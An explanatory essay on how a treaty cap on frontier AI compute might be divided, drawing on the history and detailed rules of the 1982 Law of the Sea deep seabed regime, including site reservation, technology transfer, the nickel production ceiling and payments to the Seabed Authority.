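# Common Heritage or Permanent Sovereignty: What the Deep Seabed Regime Suggests for Sharing Frontier Compute

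## What is frontier compute, and what are the two legal templates?

Frontier compute is the stock of advanced AI chips, and the data centres that house them, that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. If governments agreed by treaty to limit it, they would have to decide who may use the permitted amount. International law offers two templates for governing a valuable resource. Under common heritage, the resource belongs to humanity as a whole, and states manage it jointly and share the benefits. Under permanent sovereignty, each state and its people control the natural wealth in their own territory. Common heritage has been tried most fully on the deep seabed, under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

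### The chips and who holds them

"Compute" is short for computing power. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a large body of data, and serving the finished model to users takes more computing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and argue that governments can control compute far more easily than the other two. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate and share, whereas chips are physical objects. A large training project is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, usually in one big data centre that draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse to ship chips, and inspectors can measure the chips' capabilities. Very few firms make them, and one Taiwanese company,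 TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Nobody could seriously propose a limit on compute without these properties, but they hold only up to a point. Researchers usually count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

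*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin School, November 2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Its chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The familiar percentages match Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large computing clusters, so they describe a sample that misses much of the world's compute. The chart adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, a gap much too wide for a few months' growth to explain.

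A newer estimate that used a different method is similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to trace AI chips and found that 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on that release, the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number and 10% by performance. The share by performance is lower because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. Anyone drafting a limit would have to choose between these two units, and counting chips instead of performance nearly doubles China's measured share.

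The national figures have two limitations. First, they cover all AI compute, most of which probably does not go to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI. Since most of those developers are American, the split for frontier compute may be even more uneven. Second, the figures show where compute is located rather than who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. When one of them builds a data centre abroad, the chips count towards both the host country's total and the company's.

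### Why a cap raises the question of ownership

A compute cap here means a treaty limit on how much frontier compute may exist or be used. (Sastry and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for a physical limit on how many chips an operator can link together.) An allowance is a permitted share of compute under such a cap. It is separate from ownership of the chips, so a state could hold an allowance without owning any chips, or own chips it had no right to use.

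No such treaty exists, and no compute cap is in force anywhere. Limits on compute are already a political issue, though, because the United States unilaterally restricts which chips and chipmaking tools other countries may buy. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also found that American export controls hold back Huawei's most important ways of catching up. The United States is therefore already influencing how much compute China gets. A treaty would address how much compute every country gets, and the countries facing limits would have a say in setting them.

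A country or company that now wants more compute orders more chips, and it eventually gets them if it has the money and no export control stands in the way. According to Stanford HAI, total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so one buyer's gain need not be another's loss for long. Once a binding cap stops that growth, an extra chip running in one country means one fewer running somewhere else.

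If the drafters left the division out, whoever had chips when the treaty took effect would go on using them, so the omission would favour existing holders. Suppose states froze the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and let everyone keep their present share. On the Oxford Martin percentages, the United States would have 12.8 million, China 2.6 million, the European Union about 0.9 million, and all other countries together another 0.9 million. If the same total were divided by population, the United States, with some 4% of the world's people, would have about 0.7 million. Whether or not either division is likely, the example shows how much a country's share depends on the rule. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development across countries and collaborating on a joint AI "megaproject" among the possible aims of compute policy, though they disagree among themselves about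 which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

### Free taking, common heritage and permanent sovereignty

Both templates are easier to understand alongside the older rule for the high seas, which Walker's *The First Great Common* treats as the original shared space in international law. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, argued that nobody can possess the sea and that it must therefore stay open to all. No state owns the water, but a crew owns the fish it lands. *International environmental obligations and liabilities in deep seabed mining* (Sun, 2018) describes the principle as free access on a first-come, first-served basis. It applies by default to resources outside every state's borders when states have agreed on nothing else.

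Free taking works tolerably while there is plenty for everyone, but overfishing showed that the sea could run short. Sun draws on the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" to argue that when each user gains by taking more of a finite stock, unlimited freedom ruins the resource for all of them. Kiss (1985), in *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, also points to technology. Once states could mine the deep seabed or store weapons of mass destruction on it, a regime in which nobody owned the seabed but anyone could take its contents no longer seemed enough. Free taking was also criticized as unfair, because an equal right to take is worth little to a country that cannot afford the equipment.

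Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, put that complaint to the General Assembly in 1967, and in 1970 the Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Accounts of the principle usually give it five elements: no appropriation, joint management, shared benefits, peaceful use, and preservation for later generations. The seabed treaty's own wording, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, shows what each of them asks of states. ("The Area" is the treaty's name for the seabed and its subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction.)

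No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area or its resources, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Mining must benefit everyone, with particular consideration for developing states, and the Authority must arrange the "equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits". States may use the Area only for peaceful purposes.

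The fifth element is the least explicit. These articles do not mention later generations, and the nearest provision requires the Authority to adopt rules protecting the marine environment. Kiss states the idea more directly, as managing resources rationally so that later generations can inherit them.

A mining company can still profit, because it may own and sell the minerals it brings up if it recovered them under the Authority's rules. A crew on the high seas needs no such international licence, and Sun considers the Authority's control over access one of the critical differences between the two principles.

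The definition is less settled than a list of five elements suggests. Mirasola, in *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, finds that lawyers can safely ascribe only three commitments to the general doctrine: no sovereignty claims, some benefit to humanity at large (possibly a very small one), and peaceful use. States and scholars have disagreed for decades over whether it requires an international body and whether mining has to favour poorer countries. Sun insists that the principle has a precise legal meaning, and notes that 30 of the 59 provisions in the treaty's part on the Area concern the Authority. The two positions are compatible, since Sun is describing one treaty and Mirasola the doctrine in general. Calling compute "common heritage" would therefore settle very little by itself. A joint authority and a formula for sharing would still have to be negotiated line by line, as they were for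 the seabed.

Permanent sovereignty, by contrast, is the principle that peoples and nations have a lasting right to control their natural wealth and resources, which they should exercise for their own development and the well-being of their people. The General Assembly adopted this principle in a 1962 resolution. The state where the resource lies decides whether anyone extracts it, who does so and on what terms. It may invite foreign companies in, but it has no general duty to share the proceeds with other countries.

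Developing states campaigned for both principles in the same years and saw no contradiction between them. They wanted sovereignty over the oil and copper inside their borders, where foreign companies had been taking most of the profit. They wanted common heritage to apply to minerals outside any country's borders, which the same companies seemed likely to reach first.

| | Freedom of the high seas | Common heritage (deep seabed) | Permanent sovereignty |
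|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the resource? | Nobody, until someone takes it | Humanity as a whole; a licensed miner owns what it recovers | The state and its people |
| Who decides on its use? | Each user | An international authority | The state where it lies |
| Who profits? | Whoever gets there first | The miner, and all states through sharing, with special regard to developing ones | The state, its people and the companies it admits |
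| Who owes technology to whom? | Nobody owes any | In 1982, miners to the Authority's own mining company and to developing states; since 1994, states owe only cooperation | Nobody, unless the state makes it a condition of entry |

The common heritage column changed most in the bottom row. The 1982 terms required a miner to sell its technology on request, and Mirasola counts the removal of that duty among the changes that states made in 1994 to bring the industrial countries into the treaty.

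Frontier compute does not fully fit any of the columns. Chips sit inside national borders, which suggests sovereignty, but they are mostly privately owned manufactured goods, not part of a country's natural wealth. Unlike chips, which are already paid for and in use, the seabed's minerals lay outside every border, belonged to nobody, and were not yet being mined commercially when diplomats finished the treaty in 1982.

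In the 1970s, only a handful of industrial states had the money and engineering to mine the ocean floor, while well over a hundred countries had a vote on the rules. A negotiation over compute would begin from much the same imbalance, with two countries holding more than four-fifths of the resource. What happened when states applied common heritage to a resource that only a few of them could exploit, and how much of that experience applies to chips?

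## How did the deep seabed become common heritage?

The principle of common heritage went from a speech at the United Nations in 1967 to the text of a treaty in 1982. Commercial mining had not yet begun, and delegates did not know how much the minerals were worth, but from the start they had a fair idea of who would be able to reach them. So uncertainty about who would gain, which is often given as the reason for the agreement, only partly explains it.

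### Manganese nodules

Manganese nodules are dark lumps of metal oxide, roughly the size and shape of potatoes, that lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly under several kilometres of water. They grow by a few millimetres every million years as metals settle around a core such as a shark's tooth. Manganese and iron make up most of the metal, but prospective miners mainly wanted the nickel, copper and cobalt. The British research ship *Challenger* dredged up the first nodules in the 1870s, and for ninety years mostly scientists took an interest in them.

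John Mero, an American mining engineer, then argued in a 1965 book that companies could mine them at a profit. Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, credits the book with stirring up academic and commercial interest in the United States. Pardo, as Malta's ambassador, read out its estimates at the United Nations on 1 November 1967, and they appear in the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967):

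| Metal | Tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply at 1960 consumption | Years of supply in known land reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |

Mero estimated that a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and that the metal in it would be worth $40 to $100.

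These figures deserved more suspicion than they got. They count all the metal thought to lie on the Pacific floor, regardless of how much a ship could raise at a profit. The arithmetic is also odd, because 7.9 billion tons of copper over 6,000 years is 1.3 million tons a year, only about a third of world mine production in 1960. Galindo notes that many of Mero's predictions failed, especially those about profit. But delegates in 1967 heard that the seabed held thousands of years' worth of industrial metal and that a submersible to collect it was already under construction.

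### Pardo's proposal

The law of the time made the question urgent. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over their continental shelves, the shallow seabed next to their coasts, down to a depth of 200 metres and beyond that to wherever exploitation was possible. The boundary would therefore move outwards as machines improved. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda concluded that all submerged land on Earth already counted as some state's continental shelf. Other lawyers thought that a shelf had to be reasonably close to a coast. Pardo stressed the expansive reading, and Galindo suggests that it suited him because states would need a new treaty if the existing law led to an absurd result.

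Pardo predicted a scramble for the ocean floor larger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia. "The strong would get stronger, the rich richer," he told the committee. He called any hope poor coastal states had of doing well from a division of the floor among governments an "utter illusion", because advanced countries would not leave rich deposits alone just because a state that could not mine them had legal rights to them. He also warned that uncontrolled nodule mining would hold down prices and shrink markets for countries that depended on mineral exports. Much of the speech concerned weapons, including missile systems on the ocean floor, and the superpowers settled part of that problem separately in a 1971 arms-control treaty.

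Malta's Permanent Mission to the United Nations had set out its remedy in August, in the memorandum *Declaration and Treaty Concerning the Reservation Exclusively for Peaceful Purposes* (1967). It proposed ruling out national claims and creating an international agency to hold the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as trustee for all countries and regulate every activity there. The net profits would go primarily to the development of poor countries. In November Pardo asked the Assembly to freeze new claims while states negotiated the treaty.

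Little of this was original. In July 1966 US President Lyndon Johnson had said that the ocean bottoms must remain "the legacy of all human beings", and Pardo himself quoted a lawyers' conference that had called the high seas the common heritage of all mankind. Galindo argues that timing and audience set Malta's version apart. In 1993 Pardo wrote that his aims had been, in order of priority, to draw attention to newly independent Malta, to bring the agency's headquarters there, and to help poor countries.

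The first response was cautious. An American congressman had already asked "why the rush?", and in December 1967 the UN General Assembly recognised only a "common interest of mankind" in the seabed, not a common heritage, and set up a committee of 35 states to study the question. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who introduced the speeches collected in Pardo (1975), *The Common Heritage*, recorded that the committee had grown to 91 members by 1973. Countries without a coast wanted a part too, and in the December 1967 debate Nepal insisted that landlocked developing countries had equal rights in the seabed.

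### The moratorium and the declaration

Developing states first tried to prevent mining of the deep seabed until there were rules. In December 1969 they won a vote for resolution 2574 D, the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). It directed states and companies not to exploit the area until an international regime existed, and denied recognition to any claim there. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The opposition came mainly from industrial countries, including both the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States regarded the resolution as a non-binding recommendation.

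A year later, in 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2749, the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor*, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The Soviet bloc abstained. According to Galindo, by 1968 the Soviet Union had been calling common heritage "utopian" and warning that monopolies would profit from it.

The near-unanimity depended on wording that each side could read differently. The UN General Assembly (1970) declared that nobody may acquire rights "incompatible with the international regime to be established". The Group of 77, the bloc of developing states at the United Nations, took this to confirm that the seabed was already common property and that private claims to it were unlawful. The group had given up an express ban on mining in exchange for a principle that no state opposed. The United States and its allies thought they had conceded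 the principle and a promise to negotiate. They reasoned that a company that started mining could hardly breach a regime that did not yet exist.

Commentators never agreed on the declaration's legal force. Mann Borgese wrote that it had made common heritage a norm of international law. Mirasola finds that, until states widely adopted the Convention, many people disputed that common heritage was a legal proposition at all. The declaration also left open who would mine, who would pay, how states would divide the proceeds, and even where the common area began.

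### Who stood to gain and who stood to lose

The Assembly called a conference on the law of the sea, which opened in December 1973 and covered straits, fishing, pollution and territorial waters as well as the seabed. At an earlier U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker predicted that the seabed machinery would be "the hardest task facing the conferees".

By the time the conference began substantive negotiations in Caracas in 1974, developing states had a broader economic programme. Oil exporters had just shown that raw-material producers could raise prices by acting together. In May 1974 the Group of 77 got the General Assembly to adopt a declaration on a New International Economic Order, which called for better commodity prices, control over multinational companies, and the transfer of technology to poor countries. The seabed became a test of that programme because states could write the rules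 there before any industry existed to defend the old ones. Galindo thinks Pardo's ideas influenced the New International Economic Order more than the reverse, since Pardo's speech came seven years earlier.

The other side consisted of a few industrial countries whose companies were investing substantial sums. Mining and engineering firms from the United States, Canada, Japan and western Europe formed consortia to survey sites and test equipment. In November 1974 the American company Deepsea Ventures notified the State Department that it claimed exclusive rights to a tract of the Pacific floor. The department did not recognise the claim. In 1978 another consortium pumped up several hundred tons of nodules in a trial. These companies wanted legal title that a bank would accept, and their governments wanted metals that did not depend on foreign suppliers.

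Producers of the same metals on land had the opposite worry. Cobalt from Zaire, copper from Chile and Zambia, and nickel from Canada would have to compete with metals from nodules. Cobalt was the most exposed because, by Mero's figures, a nodule mine large enough to meet American demand for nickel would produce twice as much cobalt as the country used. The 1970 declaration had already called for minimising the harm that seabed mining might cause by changing raw-material prices. At the conference these producers pressed for a ceiling on seabed output, an issue that cut across the division between rich and poor countries. Canada and Australia wanted protection alongside Zambia and Zaire, while developing countries that bought their metals had good reason to welcome lower prices.

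Meanwhile, coastal states were making the common area smaller. Latin American and African governments led a campaign for 200-nautical-mile zones where coastal states would control all the resources, and many rich countries joined in. The zones covered more than a third of the ocean, and estimates at the time placed nearly nine-tenths of its offshore oil and gas inside them. The states that declared the seabed a common heritage were also taking its most valuable known resource out of the common area, leaving mostly nodules. Nepal proposed a common heritage fund that would have recovered some of the money for development, but the conference did not adopt it. Logue (1979), in *The Nepal Proposal for a Common Heritage Fund*, saw the proposal as a return to what Pardo had wanted.

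Australia's record shows how these interests could combine in a single delegation. In *Common Heritage or Commonwealth*, Storr found from government archives that Australia's main goal throughout was a larger continental shelf, with its oil and gas, and that common heritage was secondary. The delegation also consulted mining companies and campaigned to protect land-based producers. It supported the seabed regime in 1982, which Storr calls a "tactical concession", after securing both the larger shelf and protection for those producers.

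### The deadlock and Kissinger's offer

The conference's First Committee handled the seabed, and its main dispute was over who would mine. The Group of 77 wanted the new international authority to mine directly through its own company, the Enterprise, and to bring in private firms only on terms the authority chose. The United States wanted an agency that would issue licences to any qualified state or company. The American plan would have given developing countries royalties but no part in the industry, while the Group of 77's plan could have shut out American companies that had paid for the exploration.

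Neither side could impose its plan. The Group of 77 had the votes, but the Enterprise had no money, ships or engineers. The industrial states had all three, but without a treaty their companies would be investing in sites that most of the world considered stolen.

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered a trade in 1976. In April he accepted that the Enterprise could mine alongside states and private companies. Each applicant would propose two sites, and the authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. At the next session, that summer, he also offered to agree to a way of financing the Enterprise so that it could start at about the same time as the private miners, and to provisions for transferring technology. States would review the whole arrangement after about 25 years. In return, Kissinger wanted assured access, which meant that the authority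 could not turn away a qualified American applicant at its discretion.

This became the parallel system, with private or state miners and the Enterprise working the seabed side by side. The financing and technology terms that industrial states later attacked grew partly out of an American offer made in exchange for access. But Kissinger had not spelled out a duty on private companies to sell their technology on request. Negotiators added that in later drafts.

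Delegates kept arguing after the offer. In a later statement published by the United Nations, the First Committee's chairman still saw "a deep and rocky valley" between the delegates and a consensus text. Logue described the conference in 1979 as stalled over the nature and powers of the seabed regime. By then most delegations accepted the two-track design but disputed the size of the Enterprise's loans, the ceiling on production and the terms for technology.

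### How much did the negotiators know?

There is good evidence that the negotiators were guessing. A 1979 United Nations record describes the First Committee as working without precedent, from "assumptions which might prove to be wrong". Nobody had run a nodule mine, so nobody knew what one would cost or when it would make a profit. This uncertainty made it easier to promise shares of the proceeds, and to argue for years about income that might never come.

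But whatever else states didn't know, they knew broadly who would gain. Pardo told the committee in 1967 that "less than a handful of nations" would benefit from a free-for-all and that mineral exporters would suffer. The 1969 vote split largely along that line. The United States was confident it would have the technology to mine the seabed, while Zambia knew it would not become a seabed-mining power.

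The 1970 vote probably went unopposed more because the text left questions open than because states were unsure who would gain. States made the later concessions after agreeing to treat the conference as a package, so a government that disliked the mining rules might accept them to get a 200-mile zone or guaranteed passage through straits. Uncertainty about how much the seabed was worth also helped, but there would be less such uncertainty in negotiating a compute cap, because the holders of frontier compute already earn money from it.

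### The vote of April 1982

The conference had tried to decide everything by consensus. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981 and objected to the mining rules, asked for a recorded vote on the finished Convention. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

Of the four states that voted against the convention, only the United States did so chiefly because of the seabed provisions. Turkey and Venezuela objected to rules that affected their maritime boundaries, and Israel objected to the standing that the conference gave national liberation movements. The abstainers included Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, all of which had companies in the mining consortia. The Soviet Union and its allies also abstained, complaining that a side resolution on early investors favoured Western firms.

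The industrial countries split. France and Japan, which had their own seabed-mining programmes, voted in favour, and so did Canada and Australia, which had won some protection for their land-based mines. The Group of 77 supplied most of the 130 votes. The Convention opened for signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December, and 119 delegations signed that day, including the Soviet Union's. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign.

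## How was the 1982 seabed regime meant to work?

The 1982 Convention turned Kissinger's parallel system into detailed rules, with the Authority licensing and supervising both the Enterprise and outside contractors. Part XI sets out the general design, Annex III gives the terms for contractors, and Annex IV is the statute of the Enterprise. Article numbers below refer to the official text published by the United Nations. Nobody ever mined under these rules, and in 1994 states agreed not to apply many of them, but they are still the most detailed plan governments have written for running a resource as common heritage.

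An example application illustrates the plan. Suppose a French company and a Japanese company form a consortium to mine manganese nodules. They hope to produce 40,000 tonnes of nickel a year, along with the copper and cobalt in the same nodules.

### Applying for a site

The consortium first needs sponsors, which are states party to the Convention that vouch for a contractor and supervise it. Because the consortium has two nationalities, France and Japan must both sponsor it, and each must use its own laws to make sure the consortium keeps to its contract. A sponsor that has passed reasonable laws to do this is not liable if the consortium breaks the rules anyway. Only parties can sponsor, so an American company could not apply unless the United States joined or owners from a member state controlled the company.

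Under Article 8 of Annex III, the consortium must then propose an area large and rich enough for two mining operations and divide it into halves of equal estimated commercial value. It gives the Authority its maps, samples, and figures on nodule abundance and metal content for both halves. The Authority has 45 days to choose one half, or 90 if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete. Once the consortium signs a contract for the other half, the half the Authority chose becomes a reserved area, which only the Enterprise or developing states may mine.

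Children divide a cake the same way, with one cutting and the other choosing. The consortium doesn't know which half it will keep, so it has little reason to make one better than the other. It also pays to survey a site that somebody else will mine, which saves the Authority the cost of prospecting. But the Authority has to choose using the consortium's own data, and before anyone had run a nodule mine, "equal estimated commercial value" could only be a rough guess.

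The Enterprise gets the first chance to mine each reserved area, alone or in a joint venture. If a developing state wants the area, the Enterprise must decide within a reasonable time whether to use its first chance, and the state can apply if the Enterprise declines.

The Authority has little room to refuse an application for the consortium's own half. It takes applications in the order they arrive and must approve any that meets the financial, technical and procedural requirements. Exceptions apply to overlapping claims and to areas the Council has closed because mining there could seriously harm the environment. The Authority can also refuse a site if one sponsoring state already holds too much of the surrounding seabed, or 2% of all the seabed open to contractors.

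The Legal and Technical Commission, made up of 15 experts elected by the Council, reviews the plan. If it recommends approval, the plan is approved unless a Council member lodges a specific objection within 14 days. An objection starts a conciliation procedure, and if that fails, the Council can reject the plan only by consensus among its members other than the sponsoring states. If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, however, the consortium needs three-quarters of the Council's votes. The Convention left the Commission's voting rule to later regulations, so in 1982 no company could know how hard it would be to get a favourable recommendation.

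An approved plan becomes a contract that gives the consortium exclusive rights to the site. The Authority cannot revise it without the consortium's consent. It can suspend or end the contract only for serious, persistent and wilful violations, or if the consortium defies a final ruling against it.

### Selling the technology

To get that contract, the consortium has to accept mandatory technology transfer under Article 5 of Annex III. It first gives the Authority a general description of its equipment and methods, without trade secrets, and keeps the description up to date. The contract then requires it to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asks.

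This is a compulsory sale or licence to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", and the consortium remains free to use the technology and to license it to others. The Authority can invoke the duty only if the Enterprise itself finds that it cannot buy the same or equally good technology on the open market on such terms.

Article 5 defines technology broadly, as the specialised equipment and know-how needed to assemble, maintain and run a working system, including manuals, designs, training and technical advice. But the contractor's duty covers only technology used for "activities in the Area", and the Convention lists transport, processing and marketing separately from those activities. On that reading, the Enterprise could demand the machine that collects the nodules but not the process for extracting metal from them on land.

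Suppose a Norwegian engineering firm owns the design of the pump that lifts the nodules, and does not sell it on the open market. If the consortium has no right to pass the design on, it must get the firm's written assurance that it will supply the Enterprise on request, to the same extent as it supplies the consortium. Without that assurance, the consortium may not use the pump in the Area. If the Enterprise asks, the consortium must also try to buy the right to transfer the design, if it can do so without substantial cost. If a contractor controls the company that owns the technology and still fails to get that right, the Authority can count this against the contractor's next application.

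The rule on outside owners gives Article 5 much of its force. The Norwegian firm has no agreement with the Authority, and Norway may not be a party to the Convention, but the firm loses a customer unless it agrees to deal with the Enterprise.

A developing state can claim the same technology, but on narrower conditions. It must have applied to mine the reserved area from this consortium's application, and it may use the technology only there. It cannot pass the technology to a third country, and it has no claim if the Enterprise has already requested or received technology from the consortium.

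Every contract must contain these undertakings until ten years after the Enterprise begins commercial production. If the Enterprise took 20 years to start production, the requirement would last 30 years, and if it never started, the requirement would never expire.

Disputes go to compulsory settlement, and a contractor that breaks its undertakings risks a fine or the loss of its contract. Either party can take a dispute over price to binding commercial arbitration. If the arbitrators find the contractor's offer outside the range of fair and reasonable terms, the contractor has 45 days to improve it before the Authority can impose a penalty. The arbitrators would have had few prices to compare, since hardly anyone had bought or sold nodule-mining systems.

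If the Enterprise still cannot get the technology it needs to start in good time, the Council or the Assembly can call together the states whose companies have it. Those states must take "effective measures" to make the technology available, each within its own legal system. This last provision does mention processing as well as mining.

### Getting permission to produce

The consortium now has a site and a contract, but it cannot yet produce metal commercially. It first needs a production authorization under Article 151, which it can normally request no more than five years before it plans to start. The Authority issues authorizations until the total authorized output reaches a ceiling on seabed nickel. This part of the regime comes closest to a compute cap divided into allowances.

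The ceiling depends on growth in the world's nickel consumption. The Commission fits a trend line to the latest 15 years of figures and extends it into the future. The formula for any year *t* is:

**Ceiling(t) = [N(p) − N(b)] + 0.6 × [N(t) − N(p)]**

Here N is nickel consumption on the trend line, and *p* is the year before the first commercial production anywhere in the Area. The ceiling applies during an interim period that starts five years before the year of first production, and *b* is the year before the interim period starts. The first bracket is therefore five years of growth in demand, all of which seabed miners may supply when they begin. They may also supply 60% of any later growth. Mines on land keep the market they had in year *b* and the other 40% of the later growth.

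As an illustration with round numbers, suppose the trend value is one million tonnes in Year 0 and grows by 3% a year, and the first seabed mine is due to open in Year 6.

| Year | Trend consumption (tonnes) | Seabed ceiling (tonnes) | Left after the Enterprise's share (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | – | – |
| 5 | 1,159,000 | – | – |
| 6 | 1,194,000 | 180,000 | 142,000 |
| 10 | 1,344,000 | 270,000 | 232,000 |
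| 15 | 1,558,000 | 398,000 | 360,000 |

The Year 6 total is 180,000 tonnes, with 159,000 from growth up to Year 5 and 21,000 from 60% of the next 35,000 tonnes of growth. The last column subtracts the 38,000 tonnes that the Authority must keep for the Enterprise's initial production, which leaves 142,000. No contractor may produce more than 46,500 tonnes a year under one plan, so Year 6 has room for three mines of the largest size. The consortium's 40,000 tonnes fit if it applies early enough.

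If the trend rises by less than 3% a year, the Commission calculates the ceiling as if the rate were 3%, but the ceiling cannot exceed the trend line's actual increase since Year 0. At 1% growth, that limit is about 61,500 tonnes in Year 6. After the Enterprise's share is subtracted, 23,500 tonnes remain, which is too little for the consortium to open its mine at the planned size.

When applications exceed the ceiling, the Council must choose among them by a three-quarters majority. It must follow "objective and non-discriminatory standards" and give priority to applicants that seem most likely to perform, would pay the Authority sooner or have already invested the most. An applicant that loses gets priority in later rounds. But applications for reserved areas go first whenever fewer reserved areas than ordinary ones are in production. A consortium could therefore spend years and a lot of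 money on exploration, meet every condition of its contract, and still have to wait for permission to mine.

The ceiling applies only to nickel, but it indirectly limits the output of other metals. The United Nations' *Possible impact of the convention, with special reference to article 151* (1982), a report by the Secretary-General, collects estimates of what nodules contain and how much metal a plant could recover. If nodules contain 1.3% nickel, 1% copper and 0.25% cobalt, and the recovery rates are 95%, 95% and 60% respectively, the consortium would process about 3.2 million tonnes of nodules to get its 40,000 tonnes of nickel. It would also get about 31,000 tonnes of copper and 4,900 tonnes of cobalt. The nickel limit therefore gave only loose protection to Zaire, which was mainly worried about cobalt.

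Article 151 also promised compensation or other help to developing countries whose export earnings suffered seriously from seabed mining. Nobody knew how much help they would need. The Secretary-General's report of 2 March 1982, eight weeks before the conference adopted the Convention, gave no figure for the damage to exporters because delegates had not agreed on the data and assumptions. It cited earlier estimates, ranging from 150,000 to 350,000 tonnes, of the nickel that the ceiling would allow when mining began. It also cited published doubts about whether seabed mines could compete with cheaper mines on land. If they could not, the ceiling might never have limited production.

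Herman (1979), in *Production Ceiling Issue*, called the north–south confrontation over the ceiling exaggerated. The formula supports that view because it protected a Canadian nickel mine as much as one in a poor country, and only the compensation was limited to developing states.

### Paying the Authority

The consortium pays $500,000 with its application, and the Authority refunds whatever it does not spend processing the application. From the day the contract takes effect, the consortium owes $1 million a year, although the Authority waives this fee for any period in which a late production authorization delays the mine. Once production begins, the consortium pays the annual fee or a production charge, whichever is larger.

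Within a year of starting production, the consortium has to choose between two ways of paying. It can pay only a production charge, which is 5% of the market value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that. Or it can pay a lower production charge plus a share of its profits. The lower charge is 2% until the consortium has recovered its development costs with 10% interest, and 4% from the following year. It drops back to 2% in any year when the 4% rate would push the consortium's return on investment below 15%.

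The Authority's share of profits rises with the return on investment:

| Part of the profit that represents a return of | Share before costs are recovered | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 20% or more | 50% | 70% |

These high rates apply only to the profit that Annex III attributes to mining. If a company also processes the nodules, only part of its total profit counts as mining profit, based on the share of its investment that went into mining. A company producing cobalt, copper and nickel must count at least 25% of its profit as mining profit.

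Suppose the consortium has invested $1 billion, $300 million of it in mining, and sells $500 million of metal a year. After deducting its operating costs, the recovery of its investment and the production charge, it has $200 million left. Annex III attributes 30% of that, or $60 million, to mining, which is a 20% return on the $300 million. Until the consortium has recovered its costs, the Authority takes 35% of the first $30 million and 42.5% of the other $30 million, a total of $23.25 million.

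| | Charge only | Charge plus share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Early years, good year | $25 million | $33.25 million |
| Early years, no profit | $25 million | $10 million |
| Later years, good year | $60 million | $47 million |

The last row assumes the same sales and profits as the first. A company confident of high profits might prefer the simple charge at first, while a nervous one would choose the mixed system, which charges less in a bad year. Even if the consortium's profits later doubled to $400 million, the Authority's share would be $69 million, or about 17%. The consortium would also owe the production charge and French and Japanese income tax, and it could not deduct the tax before calculating the Authority's share.

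The Authority first pays its administrative costs from its income. It can then divide the rest among states, fund the Enterprise or compensate developing countries that export the same metals. The Convention required equitable sharing but set no formula for it. It included peoples who had not yet gained independence among those with a special claim.

### Financing the Enterprise

The Enterprise would start with no income, so Annex IV obliged every state party to help pay for its first mine. The money had to cover exploring and mining one site, transporting and processing the nodules, selling the metal, and the Enterprise's initial running costs. The Convention left a preparatory commission to set the amount.

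States cover half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine with long-term, interest-free loans, and each state lends in proportion to its share of the regular UN budget. The Enterprise borrows the other half from banks or investors, and the states guarantee that debt in the same proportions. If the mine cost $1 billion, a state that paid a quarter of the UN budget, as the United States did at the time, would lend $125 million and guarantee another $125 million. Each state must deposit promissory notes for its loan within 60 days of the Convention's entry into force, or within 30 days of joining if that is later.

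If the United States stayed out, its quarter of these payments would be missing, and the remaining states would not automatically owe more. The Assembly would have to agree by consensus on how to fill the gap.

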